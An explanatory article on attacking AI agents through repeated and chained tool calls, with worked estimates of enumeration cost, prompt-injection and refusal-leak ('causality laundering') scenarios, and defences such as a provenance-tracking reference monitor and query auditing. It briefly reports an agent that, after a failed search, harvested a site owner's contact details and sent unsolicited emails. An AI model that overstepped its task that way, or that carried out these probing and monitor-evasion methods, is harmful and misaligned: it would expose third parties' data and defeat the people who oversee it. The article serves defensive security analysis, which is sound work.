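# Abuse of AI agents through repeated and combined tool calls

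## How repeated and combined tool calls become an attack

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by choosing and calling tools, such as functions that look up an order, send an email or move money. A tool call is a request to run a named function with given arguments. Most tool calls are harmless on their own, and the software that guards agents commonly checks each call separately. An attacker can exploit this by getting an agent to repeat the same harmless call thousands of times, or to make several different calls that are harmless individually but cause damage together.

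Security specialists treat abuse through repeated and combined tool calls as a form of tool misuse. The standard definition comes from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation known for its lists of software security risks. Its *Agentic AI* (2025) defines tool misuse as manipulating an agent into abusing its authorised tools "while staying within granted permissions", and warns that agents can chain seemingly legitimate actions, which makes the abuse hard to detect. Tool misuse also has an entry in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) compiled with more than 100 contributors. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 risks in agentic AI* lists unsafe chaining of legitimate tools as one form of tool misuse.

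### The loop and the checkpoint

A control program called the harness runs the agent in a cycle, which *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes. The harness gives the model its current context, which is the user's request plus the earlier tool calls and their results. The model either proposes the next call or decides that the task is complete. If it proposes a call, the harness runs the function, adds the result to the history and repeats the cycle. Nobody writes the order of the calls in advance. For example, when a customer asks where a parcel is, the model looks up the order, finds a courier named in the result, and then looks up the courier. The recorded history of messages, calls and results is called the trace.

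Agents commonly connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A program called an MCP server offers a set of tools. The agent's side sends a tools/list request and receives each tool's name, usually a description, and a schema of its arguments. To run a tool, it sends a tools/call request with the tool's name and arguments. In July 2026, MCP's maintainers counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026), and Anthropic listed over 950 servers in its own directory (*Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, 2026). A weakness in how people guard tool calls could therefore appear in many systems.

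A system can check a tool call after the model proposes it and before it runs. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, and it requires servers to validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. Engineers call an automatic checkpoint a reference monitor. It compares every proposed action with a policy before the action runs. A very simple policy is an allowlist, a list of the only values or actions the system accepts. The function runs if the monitor approves the call. Otherwise, the refusal usually goes back to the model, which can try something else.

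### A customer-service agent with four tools

Take an invented online shop whose customer-service agent has these tools:

| Tool | Result |
|---|---|
| check_voucher(code) | Whether a voucher code is live |
| check_recipient(domain) | Whether the shop permits messages to addresses at that domain |
| read_record(id) | A customer's name, address and past orders |
| send_message(to, text) | Delivery of the text, if the recipient's domain is on the allowlist |

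A voucher code consists of two letters and four digits, so there are 26 × 26 × 10,000 = 6,760,000 possible codes, of which 500 are live. A random guess in the right format succeeds once in 13,520 tries on average. A customer who mistypes a code twice learns nothing of value, but someone who has the agent submit code after code and records the results will eventually find live vouchers that belong to other people.

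This is called enumeration, which means recovering a hidden list or format by submitting many candidates and recording the answers. It works because check_voucher is an oracle, the security term for any component whose answers let an outsider test guesses about something secret. The tool has no bug, since every answer it gave was correct and the shop built it to give such answers. Any validation tool, meaning one that reports whether a value is acceptable, is an oracle to some degree. Chinaei argues in *Causality Laundering* (2026) that the checkpoint is also an oracle, because an attacker who sends enough probes can map the access rules from which ones are allowed and which are denied.

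Voucher guessing is older than agents. OWASP's *OAT-002 Token Cracking*, an entry in a catalogue of automated threats to websites, covers the "mass enumeration of coupon numbers, voucher codes, discount tokens". A shop that protects the voucher box on its checkout page against bots may still give an agent direct access to the same database, and the agent's calls come from the shop's own system. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), tools should report problems such as a date in the wrong format with feedback that the model can use to correct itself and retry. This is sensible design, but the feedback also helps a dishonest agent improve its guesses.

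What the attacker gains depends on what was hidden. Suppose the attacker knows only that a code has six characters, each a letter or a digit, which allows 36⁶ codes, or about 2.18 billion. If the replies differ for a malformed code and an unused one, the attacker can learn the pattern of two letters and four digits, which cuts the number of possible codes by a factor of 322. The attacker has not yet found a voucher, but knowing the format is valuable in itself because it makes a hopeless search feasible, though still long.

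An allowlist is valuable for different reasons. The domains behind check_recipient may themselves be confidential, because they identify the couriers, suppliers and business customers the shop deals with. They also show a thief where the agent can send data without being refused. If one permitted domain belongs to a marketplace that gives a mailbox to anyone who registers, an attacker with a mailbox there can receive whatever the agent sends, even though the allowlist works as configured.

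A composite sequence is a series of tool calls, each acceptable alone, whose combined effect is harmful. The shop's agent needs read_record and send_message for ordinary work, such as reading an order and then writing to the courier about it. If it reads the wrong record or writes to the wrong recipient, the same two calls send a customer's address and purchase history out of the shop. OWASP describes a very similar scenario, in which an attacker chains a customer-service agent's tools to extract high-value customer records and send them out through an automated email system. In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) also generated chains that destroy data.

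### Why approval call by call misses both

A checkpoint that evaluates each call separately bases its decision only on the tool's name, the arguments, and perhaps the caller's identity. It doesn't count earlier attempts, so it approves the 9,000th well-formed guess at a voucher code just as it approved the first. A stricter rule on the code itself would not help, because any rule that refused the 9,000th guess would also refuse the first, along with every customer with a real voucher.

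With the leak, the missing input is provenance, the record of where a value came from before the agent used it in a call. A send_message call contains a recipient and a string of text. Text with a name and a street address could be a legitimate message to a courier. Only the earlier steps show whether the address belongs to the customer in the conversation and whether that customer wanted it sent.

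Tiffany and colleagues use a tool called send_money as their example. Calling it is correct if the user asked the agent to refund whoever sent money last week, but it is theft if the user asked for a summary of the inbox. A fixed rule must either allow the tool, which leaves the theft possible, or forbid it, which blocks the refunds. A rule written for each task works better, but it must be able to refer to earlier results, because the agent learns the correct recipient and amount only after reading the transaction history.

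Checks on single calls are still useful. If read_record returns only the record of the customer who is logged in, the simplest version of the leak disappears, and this restriction is a sensible first step for a shop that lacks it. But the agent can still read the customer's own record, which it is allowed to do, and then send it to a stranger. The restriction also cannot apply when an agent serves staff who are entitled to open any record.

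A human approver can remember earlier requests and might notice the fortieth voucher check in a row, but people tire. OWASP lists flooding reviewers with requests as a separate threat because it leads to rushed approvals, and an enumeration attempt that needs permission for every call would cause such a flood. The server has even less information by default, since the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol removed the sessions that linked one client's calls.

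This kind of harm doesn't require an attacker. Tiffany and colleagues mention a web-browsing agent that got a "not found" result during a search and persisted by collecting the site owner's contact details and sending unsolicited emails. An honest agent retrying a voucher check and an agent working for a thief can look much alike for the first few calls, which makes it hard to decide when to step in.

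### Three attackers

Whether a defence works depends on who is attacking, and published defences differ a good deal in whom they have in mind.

The simplest case is a malicious user who talks to the agent directly. In the shop, this is a customer, or someone in control of a customer's account, who asks for one voucher check after another and reads the replies. The user has to get the agent to make each call, and the agent may refuse. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tested customer-service agents against users who pressured them, and undefended agents called a forbidden tool or made an unauthorised change in 17.3% of the adversarial episodes. That figure measures how often agents yield to pressure, and is only weak evidence of how they handle requests that look innocent and need no pressure. The customer-service risks in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a system for testing agents by attacking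 them, include users who extract other customers' personal data, one victim at a time or in bulk.

An attacker can carry out prompt injection without access to the conversation by planting instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a calendar invitation. The model then follows them as though they came from its user. This can happen because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. In the shop, the planted text might sit in the delivery notes of an order, where read_record would return it. The person in the conversation is then an innocent customer. The attacker usually sees none of the agent's replies and needs another way to get results out, so send_message matters far more to them than to a malicious user, who can read the replies on screen.

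The third attacker is a worst-case assumption. Tiffany and colleagues suppose that the adversary has taken complete control of the model, through injected instructions, a poisoned memory or altered weights, and can make it propose any tool call. Warnings in the model's instructions and its training to refuse then offer no protection, and only checks outside the model still work. Security engineers like this assumption because a defence that works under it does not depend on how easily a particular model can be manipulated.

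A defense that stops a hijacked agent will not necessarily stop a malicious user, so the three cannot simply be ranked by strength. Tiffany and colleagues derive their policy from the user's request and assume that the request is genuine, so a harmful request produces a policy that permits the harm. They leave such requests to other safeguards. Chinaei puts malicious users out of scope. Li and colleagues instead consider an attacker who types to the agent directly and cannot tamper with what its tools return.

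In the shop, a cap on voucher checks per customer account hampers a malicious user who has one account, but it does less against an injector whose planted text reaches many customers' conversations, because each customer's account has its own allowance. A rule that lets the agent send a record only to the customer who asked for it would stop the injector's leak, but it wouldn't stop a malicious user from requesting a stranger's record and having it sent to their own address.

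## Estimating how many calls reveal a hidden list or format

The number of calls an attacker needs depends on what is hidden, what the attacker already knows and how much each reply reveals. This number is worth calculating before choosing a defence because it can vary by factors of thousands. In the invented shop, an attacker limited to 50 voucher checks would have less than a 1% chance of finding a live code, but one who had seen a few of the shop's vouchers would succeed more than half the time.

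### What one answer is worth

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, enough to halve the number of possibilities. It carries a full bit only when yes and no are equally likely. Ten questions like "is it above 500?" are enough to find a number between 1 and 1,000. If the shop's tool answered such questions, 23 would be enough to identify any one of the 6,760,000 possible voucher codes, since 2²³ is about 8.4 million.

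The check_voucher tool accepts only complete codes, and its answer is nearly always no. If the probability of a yes is p, each answer gives −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of information on average. With 500 live codes, p is 1 in 13,520 and the average is about 0.0011 bits, roughly a thousandth of the 1 bit from a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

If the attacker has no other information, choosing guesses cleverly doesn't reduce the number of calls needed in the worst case. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, considered a secret that is one of the 2ⁿ strings of n zeros and ones, and a learner who may ask only whether a given string is the secret, which Angluin called a membership query. Each "no" eliminates only one string, so the learner needs 2ⁿ − 1 questions in the worst case. By the same reasoning, finding one particular voucher, such as a refund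 code that the shop issued to a single customer, could take 6,759,999 checks.

### The cost of a first hit

A voucher thief rarely needs a particular code, because any live one will do. Suppose K of N candidates are valid, and the attacker tries candidates in random order without repeating any. The expected number of guesses, counting the successful one, is

(N + 1) / (K + 1)

The formula follows from listing all N candidates in the order the attacker will try them. The K valid values divide the N − K invalid ones into K + 1 stretches, including the one before the first valid value and the one after the last. Because the order is random, every stretch has the same average length, (N − K)/(K + 1). The attacker tries every value in the first stretch and succeeds on the next guess, so the average number of guesses is (N − K)/(K + 1) + 1 = (N + 1)/(K + 1).

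For the shop, this is 6,760,001/501, or about 13,493 guesses. An attacker who guesses at random and sometimes repeats a code needs 13,520 on average, only 27 more. At this stage, an agent that forgets its failed guesses is therefore nearly as useful to a thief as one that remembers them.

The number of guesses needed varies widely around the average. Half of all such searches succeed within about 9,400 guesses, and one in a hundred succeeds within 136. The expected number of guesses grows in proportion to the number of vouchers sought, so finding ten takes about 135,000 guesses on average. A defender can also estimate losses, since the expected number of vouchers lost to m different guesses is m × K/N, whether the guesses come from one account or a hundred.

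If the attacker learns that the shop uses only three letter pairs, one for each current campaign, 3 × 10,000 = 30,000 candidates remain, including all 500 live codes. The expected number of guesses falls to 30,001/501, or about 60. An average answer now carries about 0.12 bits, a hundred times more than before, although the tool and its replies haven't changed.

The pairs may be easy to learn from a few vouchers in newsletters or on a forum where shoppers swap discounts. An attacker who also suspects that one campaign is much larger than the others would try its pair first. If 300 of the 500 live codes share that pair, the first hit takes about 33 guesses.

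So N should be the number of candidates an informed attacker would still consider plausible, which can be far smaller than the number the format allows. In this example, a shop that used the format alone would overestimate its safety margin by a factor of 225. If the shop instead drew ten characters at random from the 36 letters and digits, 500 live vouchers would be spread among 36¹⁰ candidates, and a first hit would take about 7.3 trillion guesses. Collecting old vouchers would not shorten the search, because random codes cannot be predicted from earlier ones.

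### Replies that turn a product into a sum

These figures assume that the tool returns only yes or no. Suppose a developer tries to make check_voucher more helpful by having it identify the first wrong character in a rejected code. The attacker can now solve one position at a time. Each of the two letters takes at most 26 tries, and each of the four digits at most 10. The attacker can therefore find a target code in at most 92 tries, where blind guessing might have taken millions.

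With 500 live codes, the tool would presumably report the first character at which the guess no longer matches any live code. The bound of 92 still holds because the attacker only has to extend a prefix of at least one live code.

The error message lets the attacker work out the six positions one at a time, so the maximum number of calls is the sum of the options at each position instead of their product. *Fuzzing with Fast Failure Feedback* (Gopinath, Bendrissou et al., 2020) uses this effect to test software. Fuzzing means feeding a program many generated inputs to find bugs, and it works poorly when the program rejects nearly all of them as malformed. The chance of producing the four-character fragment [{}] from random bytes is about one in four billion. The paper's tool, bFuzzer, builds an input one byte at a time, replacing the latest byte if the program treats the input as wrong and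 keeping it if the program treats the input as merely incomplete. An input of L bytes then takes at most 256 × L attempts instead of 256ᴸ, so four bytes take at most 1,024.

bFuzzer needs no sample inputs and no access to the program's code. It does need the program to distinguish incomplete from incorrect input, or to report how far it read before failing. Many programs already do one of these to help users fix mistakes. On five test programs, bFuzzer reached more of the code than a rival that could observe the program's internal comparisons in all but one case.

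Coarser feedback reduces the number of tries by less. Gopinath and colleagues discuss programs that read several bytes before checking them, so an attacker must guess each block as a whole. If check_voucher reported only whether the letters or the digits were wrong, and checked the letters first, finding one target code would take up to 676 + 10,000 = 10,676 tries. That is far more than 92, but still hundreds of times fewer than an exhaustive search would take.

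Using different error messages for malformed and unused codes also lets an attacker discover the format in few calls. An attacker who knows only that a voucher has six characters, each a letter or a digit, can test one string for each of the 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns. Finding a valid code then takes about 13,493 guesses, compared with about 4.3 million if every failure looked the same. Uniform error messages would remove this shortcut but make it harder for honest customers to spot typing mistakes.

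### When the hidden values have familiar names

An attacker can probe an allowlist of domains by writing a dictionary of courier companies, packaging suppliers, mail providers and online marketplaces, perhaps with help from a language model, and submitting each name to check_recipient. This takes as many calls as there are names in the dictionary. The measure used for vouchers would make the allowlist look safer than it is, because it counts the enormous number of possible domain names rather than the likely ones.

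Suppose the shop permits 40 domains, and 30 of them appear in a dictionary of 2,000 names. The formula applies with N = 2,000 and K = 30. The first hit takes about 65 calls if the attacker tries the names in random order, or fewer if the likeliest names come first. After 2,000 calls, the attacker has found all 30. Repeating the same dictionary won't reveal the other ten, which may be small suppliers with unusual names.

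The shop can't make its couriers' names longer and harder to guess, as it could with voucher codes, because it doesn't choose the names. A "no" might also reveal something, such as that the shop has no relationship with a particular supplier. An attacker may need only one of these answers. For example, someone who can register a mailbox at a marketplace can find out with a single call whether the agent may write to it.

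### Learning a format from accepted and rejected inputs

An attacker can work out a simple format, such as two letters and four digits, by trying the obvious patterns. Other tools take structured inputs, such as search filters, file paths or small programs, and the attacker may not know the rules for these inputs. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how much someone can learn about such rules from accept-or-reject answers.

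The classic method, Dana Angluin's L* algorithm of 1987, learns any format that a finite automaton can check. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string one character at a time, moves between a fixed number of states and accepts or rejects the string at the end. An automaton for the shop's voucher format has eight states. Seven record how many correct characters it has read, from zero to six, and the eighth records that the string has broken the format.

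L* finds the states by attaching the same endings to different beginnings and checking whether the verdicts agree. For example, A and Q are interchangeable as first characters because AB1234 and QB1234 are both well formed. 7B1234 is not, so 7 leads to a different state. Once every known beginning, extended by any one character, matches a known state, the learner builds a complete automaton and submits it for a correctness check.

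That last question is an equivalence query. A teacher who knows the format either confirms the automaton or supplies a counterexample, which is a string the automaton classifies wrongly. *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Oxford, uses the example of strings of a and b in which the number of b's leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The learner's first automaton accepts nothing. The teacher returns bbb as a counterexample, and after a second round with the same string the learner has all four states.

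The notes also show that with m states, an alphabet of s characters and counterexamples no longer than n, L* makes at most m²(1 + s) + m log₂ n membership queries and at most m equivalence queries. For the voucher format, with eight states, 36 characters and counterexamples of length six, the limit is about 2,400 membership queries. That is far more than the 64 tries above because L* doesn't assume that the format is a simple pattern of letters and digits.

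A validation tool answers only the membership queries, which aren't enough because infinitely many such formats agree with any finite set of accept-or-reject answers, as lecture material from the University of Warsaw points out. Knowing a limit on the number of states doesn't solve the problem. Angluin (1990), in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries*, attributes this to an easy argument about passwords. An automaton that accepts a single password needs few states, but the number of yes-or-no guesses needed to find the password grows exponentially with its length.

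An attacker therefore needs a substitute for the teacher. One real voucher is a partial substitute, because it is a counterexample to the initial guess that nothing is valid. Angluin also showed that a learner can replace equivalence queries with random examples labelled valid or invalid, if an approximately correct answer is enough. Genuine inputs can thus matter more than a few hundred extra guesses, and they come from places the tool's owner may not be watching, such as manuals, screenshots and other people's messages.

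Nested formats, such as JSON or a programming language, are harder. They need a context-free grammar, whose rules can refer to themselves, so that one bracketed expression can contain another. *Inferring Input Grammars from Dynamic Control Flow* (2019) cites a theorem of Angluin and Kharitonov that no method can recover such grammars from a polynomial number of membership queries alone. Practical tools avoid this limit by starting with valid examples. *Synthesizing Program Input Grammars* (2016) introduced one such tool, GLADE, and noted that it could learn the format of a remote program.

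*Learning Highly Recursive Input Grammars* (Kulkarni, Lemieux and Sen, 2021) presents Arvada, a tool that improves on GLADE. Arvada swaps fragments of the example inputs and checks whether the program still accepts them. If the program accepts its input both when n is replaced by (n+n) and when (n+n) is replaced by n, Arvada treats the two as instances of one rule, which it can then nest to any depth. But it cannot discover a feature that the examples never use. In the paper's demonstration, the true grammar allowed comparisons with `==`, but neither example contained one, so the learned grammar had no such rule.

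Later tools changed how they choose the fragments. Arefin, Shetiya and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Deterministic Black-box Context-free Grammar Inference*, built TreeVada, which assumes that brackets mark nesting and so avoids many pointless swaps. *V-Star* (2024) keeps both of Angluin's query types and applies them to nested formats. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Free Grammar Inference for Complex Programming Languages in Black Box Settings*, built Crucio, which breaks long examples into short ones before it compares them. They counted the queries that three tools sent to the program under study:

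| Format | TreeVada | Kedavra | Crucio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 370 | 580 | 1,430 |
| JSON | 3,260 | 4,000 | 20,390 |
| XML | 9,480 | 62,270 | 56,060 |
| Java | No result | No result | 1,778,050 |

For JSON, the tools started with 71 valid examples averaging about four characters, and Crucio learned the format perfectly, as far as the tests could show. For Java, Crucio started with 254 programs, and its grammar accepted 93% of the valid test programs but also accepted some invalid ones. An attacker may not need that much accuracy, since a partial grammar can be enough to produce inputs that a tool accepts. Even so, the thousands of rejected calls made while learning a format are easy to notice. An attacker who can read the tool's code can avoid these calls, because methods such as the one in *Inferring Input Grammars from Code with Symbolic Parsing* (2025) infer the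 format from the code.

### What an agent reveals without any guessing

With an agent, the search is often unnecessary, because the model must be given instructions for calling the tools. Each tool's argument schema may contain a pattern that specifies the exact voucher format. It may also list every permitted value of an argument, which puts the allowlist in the model's context, where a user might get it by asking. A tool description with a realistic sample voucher code would reveal one of the three letter pairs.

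The model's explanations can also leak information. A web page can show the same short message for every failed voucher while the server logs the details. If the tool returns those details to the agent, the model's reply may include them, for example that the code looks right but the spring campaign ended last week. The customer then learns that the format is correct and the letter pair is out of date. A defender should therefore count everything the agent can tell the user, not only what the tool was supposed to reveal.

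The agent also makes guessing easier. One message asking it to try likely variations of a code can produce dozens of tool calls, so counting messages understates the number of guesses.

*From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) describes how an attacker might collect such information from Varda, a fictional travel agent. Because Varda is fictional, the account illustrates a risk but doesn't measure how often it occurs. Amit works for Akamai, which sells security products for websites and AI applications.

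The attacker first reconstructs three of Varda's instructions from its refusals and its answers to questions about procedure. One of them forbids a booking without a successful payment on record. Further questions reveal nine tools on three servers and the inputs they require. The booking tool needs one identifier for the flight offer and another for the payment. After an ordinary purchase, the attacker asks to see the payment tool's output and learns the names of its six fields. Normal searches and booking enquiries then show how the system refers to its records and that flight offers expire. The offer identifier doesn't appear in the user interface, but Varda supplies it on request because nobody had classified it as sensitive.

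In Amit's scenario, the attacker gets a ticket without paying and without enumerating payment identifiers, because the booking server never checks the identifier against the payment records. Guessing a real identifier would be hopeless, since they are long and random. The number of calls needed to guess one is only relevant if the tool that receives it checks whether it is genuine.

In an earlier study, Akamai researchers put simple, single questions to chatbots on more than 170 real websites, all built with products from outside vendors. They counted 85% of their questions about capabilities as successful, and 40% of those about what the assistant was not allowed to do. When they asked whether the assistant could search documents or a knowledge base, 54% of the attempts succeeded, and every successful reply was a yes.

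Akamai reports that 45% of replies answered whether the assistant could act through connected systems, but only 24% of those answers, or about 11% of all replies, indicated that it had tools. The company calls its results a lower bound because it tried no follow-up questions or elaborate tricks. But language models sometimes describe abilities they don't have, and the published account doesn't say how many of the answers were accurate. Independent figures would also be useful because both of Akamai's articles recommend the company's own product for detecting this kind of probing.

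### Ranking tools by leakage

A defender can use these calculations to decide which tools need attention first. Starting from the secrets works best, because several tools may leak the same one. In the shop, removing check_recipient wouldn't hide the allowlist, since send_message refuses the same domains. Probing with send_message is riskier for the attacker, though, because each correct guess delivers a message that somebody may notice.

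For each secret, the procedure is as follows:

1. Write down what an attacker could do with one hit, and whether one is enough.
2. Count the candidates that remain after reading the tool descriptions, the schemas and any examples in public view.
3. List every distinguishable reply that can reach the user, including the model's paraphrases of errors.
4. Calculate the attacker's calls and divide by the number an honest user would make for the same kind of task.

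The last figure is a safety margin. The table gives it for the shop, assuming plain yes-or-no replies, an honest customer who checks a voucher up to three times, and an honest task that checks one recipient.

| Secret | What the attacker knows | Expected calls | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one marketplace is on the allowlist | Its name | 1 | 1 |
| A live voucher | The format and the three letter pairs | 60 | 20 |
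| Any permitted domain | A dictionary of 2,000 names, 30 of them permitted | 65 | 65 |
| A live voucher | The format only | 13,493 | About 4,500 |

Secrets with a small margin and a serious consequence belong at the top. At a margin of 1, the attacker's call is identical to an honest user's, so counting calls cannot help. The shop would have to withhold the answer or make sure that knowing a permitted domain is harmless, for example by allowing individual addresses instead of a whole marketplace. A margin of 20 leaves only a little room for a cap, because a lucky attacker needs far fewer calls than average. With a margin in the thousands, even a generous cap would make a single account unlikely to succeed.

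If check_voucher reports the first wrong character, finding a live code takes at most 92 calls, even for someone who has never seen one of the shop's vouchers, and the margin in the bottom row drops from about 4,500 to at most about 30. Ordinary business decisions can have a similar effect. If the marketing team issued another 4,500 vouchers under the same three letter pairs, the expected number of guesses to a first hit would fall from 60 to 6 with no change to the tool.

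## Deciding what a refusal may reveal

Denial feedback is whatever someone can learn from the fact that a tool or checkpoint refused a call, the wording of the error, or the time it took to arrive. It can shorten a search, as the different messages for malformed and unused voucher codes did. It can also reveal a secret without any search, as when the shop's agent replies that a certain person's record is restricted and so confirms that the person is a customer.

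### How a blocked call can still leak

Chinaei describes an agent that can read files and send emails. A planted instruction makes it try to read /etc/shadow, where Linux systems keep hashed passwords, and the checkpoint refuses. If the error is "permission denied" rather than "file not found", the agent can infer that the file exists. The planted instruction then makes it send an email saying so. The email is short, contains no password and repeats nothing that a tool returned, so a filter that checks for stolen data lets it through.

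Chinaei calls this pattern causality laundering and defines it by four conditions:

1. The enforcement layer denies an action.
2. A later action has an observable side effect, such as sending data to an outsider.
3. No successful flow of data through tool outputs connects the denied action to the later one.
4. The denial influenced the later action, so the agent would have behaved differently if it had not tried the denied action or had not seen the denial.

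The third condition explains why common defences miss the attack. Many of them use taint tracking, which labels data from a sensitive or untrusted source and follows the label through later calls. A refused call returns no data, so taint tracking has nothing to label. The fourth condition rules out coincidence, but nobody can check it directly because the influence passes through the model's internal reasoning.

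The definition of causality laundering covers only refusals by the enforcement layer. When check_voucher reports that a code is not live, the call has succeeded and returned an ordinary result. Repeatedly guessing voucher codes is therefore enumeration but not causality laundering, and a defence against one may not work against the other.

Chinaei distinguishes three variants. In one, denial inference exfiltration, the agent learns a single fact from a single refusal and immediately sends it out, as in the password-file example.

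Multi-probe fingerprinting collects many outcomes before sending anything. Suppose the invented shop also has an agent for its staff, and the checkpoint lets each employee open only some suppliers' files. Planted text makes the agent try 40 supplier names and record which ones the checkpoint allows. Each outcome carries at most one bit, so a single refusal may look too trivial to investigate, but together the 40 outcomes show which of those suppliers the employee deals with. They fit into ten hexadecimal characters, which would pass for an order reference in an email.

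In laundered composition, the agent passes information from a refusal through a permitted tool before putting it in a message. For example, it might use a calculator to turn "denied" into a number and then include the number in an email. A monitor that looks for similar wording, or for two suspicious calls in a row, would miss this.

A malicious user can ask for 40 files and read the 40 refusals on screen. No outgoing message is sent, so a monitor that checks only tool calls does not detect the information leaking through the refusals.

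### Linking each refusal to the next call

Chinaei proposes a defence called the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), a program that sits between the agent and its tool servers and checks every call. ARM records how calls and data depend on one another in a provenance graph. The graph has a node for each tool call, each piece of returned data and, where needed, each field within that data. Links run from a call to the data it produced, and from the data to any later call that used it.

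ARM also adds a node for every call it denies. It links that node to the agent's next call with what Chinaei calls a counterfactual edge, meaning the next call might have been different without the denial. Before a call runs, ARM searches the graph for a path that reaches the call through such an edge, and refuses the call if it finds one. ARM can't detect whether the denial influenced the model, so it infers influence from closeness in time.

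The same graph records how far ARM should trust each piece of data. From least to most trusted, the levels are tool descriptions, untrusted tool outputs, trusted tool outputs, the user's messages and the operator's instructions. ARM gives each call the trust level of the least trusted data in its history and, by default, refuses calls below the level of trusted tool outputs.

Chinaei compared ARM with a simpler baseline that checked only whether a value had appeared earlier in the agent's tool history. All other checks were identical. ARM blocked the attack in each of three scenarios, and the baseline missed all three:

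| Scenario | What the agent does | How ARM detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Causality laundering | Tries to read the password file, then emails that it exists | The link from the denied call |
| Transitive taint | Reads an untrusted email about a $50,000 transfer, has a tool reformat it and sends the result to the finance department | The path back through the reformatting tool |
| Mixed fields | Looks up a contact whose name is trusted but whose email address came from an attacker, then writes to that address | A separate trust level for each field |

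The checks took less than a millisecond and used no language model. But Chinaei designed each scenario so that one feature of ARM would decide the outcome. The result confirms that the features work as intended, but it is weak evidence of how many real attacks ARM would stop. Chinaei tested only one variant of causality laundering, a single refusal followed by an email. Chinaei ran no benchmarks in which leading models chose the calls, and malicious users were out of scope.

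A further weakness of the password-file scenario is that the refusal reveals nothing about the computer. ARM refuses the read because the path matches a built-in list of sensitive locations. It checks the list before the request reaches the file system, so it would also refuse on a computer that had no such file. The agent can learn only that the path is on ARM's list, and its claim that the file exists is a guess. The scenario does show that ARM can block an email that follows a refusal.

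ARM can also block harmless calls. Chinaei acknowledges this but doesn't measure how often it happens. If the shop's agent mistypes a courier's domain and the checkpoint refuses the message, ARM would also refuse the corrected message because it is the next call. If followed literally, the published algorithm would then record the second refusal as another denied action and link it to the third call, so a single mistake would lock the agent out.

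A shop could avoid the lockout by applying the rule only to calls that send data out. But an attacker could then insert a harmless lookup after the refusal. The lookup would be linked to the refusal, and an email that used none of the lookup's output would pass. Chinaei says that ARM can miss such delayed chains and suggests an adjustable time window. A longer window would catch more of them but also block more legitimate work. ARM's separate cap of 100 calls per tool would interrupt a very long scan but not a scan of 40 suppliers.

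### Small questions hidden inside large ones

Database researchers studied refusals long before AI agents existed. A statistical database answers questions about groups, such as the total salary of a department, while keeping each person's record confidential. An obvious safeguard is to refuse questions about very small groups. The database must also refuse questions about nearly everyone, because subtracting the answer from the overall total would reveal the figure for the few people left out.

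Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker* (1979), showed that this safeguard almost always fails. Their example is a database of 12 people at a hypothetical university, which answers only questions about groups of 2 to 10. Dodd is the only female professor of computer science, so the database refuses to give the total salary of female computer science professors. It does answer these two questions:

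- The total salary of all women is $90,000.
- The total salary of all women except female computer science professors is $75,000.

The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary. The description used in the second question is an individual tracker, an idea Denning and colleagues took from earlier work by Schlörer. The questioner needs some knowledge of the target to build a tracker and has to build a new one for each person.

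Their own contribution, the general tracker, works for the whole database. Let C be the group that the database refuses to discuss, T some medium-sized group, and Q the total for everyone. Then

total(C) = total(C or T) + total(C or not T) − Q

The two groups on the right together contain everyone once and the members of C a second time, so subtracting Q leaves the total for C. In the example, if T is the men, then the men and Dodd together earn $119,000, the women earn $90,000 and everyone earns $194,000, which again gives $15,000 for Dodd. If k is the size of the smallest permitted group and n is the number of people, any T with between 2k and n − 2k members works. Denning and colleagues found that almost all databases have such a group and that it is usually easy to find. Limits strict enough to interfere with this method would make the database useless for statistics and still leave its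 records exposed.

An agent with a reporting tool has the same problem. Suppose the shop adds a tool that gives total spending for any group of at least ten customers. A manager's agent could ask about a group of 30 and then about the same group without one customer. Both calls would pass, and the difference between the totals would be that customer's spending. To prevent this, the checkpoint has to check each question together with the earlier answers.

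### Refusals that the asker could have predicted

A checkpoint that does so is called a query auditor. It refuses a question if the answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal somebody's data. This stops the subtraction above, but the refusals themselves can leak information.

Suppose the shop's reporting tool gives the largest order in a group, and an auditor protects the value of each customer's order. Someone asks for the largest order among Ana, Ben and Cleo, and the tool answers £90. The next question is the largest order among Ana and Ben. There are two possibilities:

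- The true answer is also £90. Ana or Ben placed an order of that size, but the asker can't tell which, and learns only that Cleo's order was no larger.
- The true answer is lower, say £40. Cleo must then have placed the £90 order.

An auditor that looks at the true answer would reply in the first case and refuse in the second. But an asker who knows how the auditor works can infer from the refusal that Cleo's order was the largest, so the refusal reveals Cleo's £90 just as the answer would have. *Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides by Shmatikov, gives a similar example from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. Three secret numbers add up to 15, and the auditor refuses to reveal the largest. It would refuse only if all three numbers were 5.

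Refusing to answer a question can itself leak information about the data. *Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005), whose later journal version is titled *Denials leak information* (2013), proposes making the auditor simulatable. This means that someone who sees only the questions and the earlier answers, and never the data, could reproduce the auditor's decisions to answer or refuse, so a refusal gives the asker no new information.

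In the example, a simulatable auditor starts from the first answer, £90, and checks every set of orders that fits it. In some of these sets, only Cleo spent £90, so an answer to the second question could expose Cleo. The auditor therefore refuses whatever the orders were, and the asker could have predicted the refusal. The auditor can still answer a question about the largest order among three other customers, as long as no possible answer would identify one person's order.

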